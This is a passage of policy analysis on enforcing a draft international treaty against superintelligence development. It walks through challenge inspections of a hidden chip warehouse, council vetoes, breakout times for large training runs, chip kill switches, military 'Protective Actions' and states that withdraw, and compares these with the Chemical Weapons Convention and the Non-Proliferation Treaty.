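1. **Evidence.** Japan passes the technician's account to the treaty's agency, which compares it with sales records, satellite images and other governments' intelligence. The evidence must be credible, but the draft does not define the word.
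2. **Request for an explanation.** Japan notifies the United States, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to answer it.
3. **Request for an inspection.** If the answer does not satisfy Japan, it asks the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. In an urgent case, it could make this request at once.
4. **Approval.** The council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must agree by consensus.
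5. **Access.** The United States must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until they enter, officials from another party may watch the warehouse and search people and vehicles that leave. Both Japan and the United States must have approved the inspectors, and the team reports only what is relevant to the treaty.
6. **Finding.** The council decides, again by consensus, whether there was a violation.
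7. **Response.** It can order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes.

If Japan waits for the full explanation and the council agrees immediately, inspectors reach the warehouse about six days after the complaint. That is quick for arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation alone.

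If the violator is a rogue researcher or a private company, the host government could usually send the police, seize the chips and prosecute under its own law. The international procedure matters most when that government is unwilling to act or is itself the violator.

### The accused state's veto

At the fourth step, the United States could veto the inspection, because the council decides by consensus. Any council member can block inspections of its own territory or its allies' territory. The United States is one of the two countries with most of the leading companies, so the procedure is weakest where a violation would matter most. If an inspection did go ahead, the accused member could still block the finding.

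Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead by default unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The accused state can limit inspectors' access to unrelated secrets, and it has up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them inside the site. An AI treaty would probably need faster access, but it could copy the voting rule. It would first need a larger council, because excluding the accused from a council of two would leave only its rival to decide.

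Better rules may not be enough if states don't use them. Scher notes that no state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. No state demanded one even over Syria's chemical attacks or the Salisbury poisoning, when governments had serious suspicions. These cases weaken the explanation that the threat of inspection deters violations and that governments can settle most doubts quietly.

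Governments probably hesitate to request inspections because a request is a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and a guilty state can claim it was cleared. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. An AI treaty could hold some inspections every year at randomly chosen sites, so that a visit would not imply guilt. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, nearly three times the number of nuclear inspections that the United States wanted in 1963. This limit suggests that the drafters expect inspections to be used regularly.

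A veto in the council can also stop a party from inspecting a site, but the party does not need the council's consent to attack it. The draft lets any party take Protective Actions on credible evidence, as a last resort and with a public explanation, and the council reviews them afterwards. This review also requires consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. A government that could not get an inspection might therefore turn to sabotage, although an inspection might have shown that its suspicion was wrong.

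### Proving intent before a model exists

In the warehouse case, the MIRI draft's presumption of intent for oversized training runs would help the accuser. Inspectors would need to find only the chips and evidence of a large run. Even without evidence of a run, failing to register the chips would be a violation.

The presumption does not cover research. A team with eight chips could break the ban on research while staying below every training limit. To justify Protective Actions, an accuser would need credible evidence that the team's work was "aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence. Before a model exists, that evidence consists of notes, code, messages and what people say. Researchers usually keep records to remember what they have tried, so a search could find evidence. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps issued by a judge the host country has accepted in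 advance.

The records may still not show what the team was trying to build, so a sensible treaty would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Unregistered experiments could lead to closer monitoring without any proof of intent, but force would require much stronger evidence than suspicious entries in a notebook. The MIRI draft allows graduated responses like these but does not require them.

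### Breakout time

Detection helps only if it comes early enough. Daley warns that a system which discovers a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Governments could bomb the data centre, but copies of the weights would still exist elsewhere.

A state with 10,000 hidden H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP before the five days allowed for an explanation ran out. With 1,000, it would need 29 days, which leaves time for an inspection if the suspicion arises in the first three weeks. There would be even less time to respond if a party openly defied the treaty and used its declared chips. A site with 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in an afternoon, perhaps before foreign leaders could agree on a response.

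These times are how long it would take to break the limit, which is much easier than building superintelligence. Developers have trained many models above 10^24 FLOP without catastrophe. A dangerous model might need a hundred times as much compute, which would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months, or it might need very little compute and a new method. Nobody knows how much it would need, so treaty drafters have no firm breakout time to plan around.

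Governments could lengthen the time a state would need to break out of the treaty in several ways. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They reject this because it would also end the useful services that existing models provide. Less drastic options include switches that let each power permanently disable the other's chips, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and placing data centres in third countries, which could seize them. A power might refuse any of these for fear that its rival would use the switch in an unrelated crisis.

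Daley would rather speed up the response through continuous records during training, rapid challenges, and consequences agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. This seems more acceptable than a foreign off switch. It suits declared sites well but adds little against hidden ones, which produce no records to check.

### States outside the treaty

A treaty cannot oblige a country that never joins to accept inspections. For such countries, the MIRI draft relies first on its export controls, which would do less against a country that already had enough chips or its own chip factories.

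If denial failed, the draft would allow Protective Actions against non-members too, citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Many international lawyers would therefore regard a strike on a data centre as illegal without the Security Council's approval. The parties' promise not to retaliate against one another for such strikes would not bind a non-member that was attacked, and nuclear powers might not keep it even among themselves.

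Scher and colleagues cite actions against Iran as precedents, from the Stuxnet worm, which destroyed centrifuges, to the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. The strikes did heavy damage, but Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA within weeks, so other governments knew less about what remained. Force would probably achieve less against AI, because copies of a model's weights and the method may survive.

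Members can also leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. A state that wanted to race for superintelligence would have little reason to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and years of sanctions have not made it give up its arsenal. If the United States or China left in the same way, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power, relying on sanctions, and resuming its own research.
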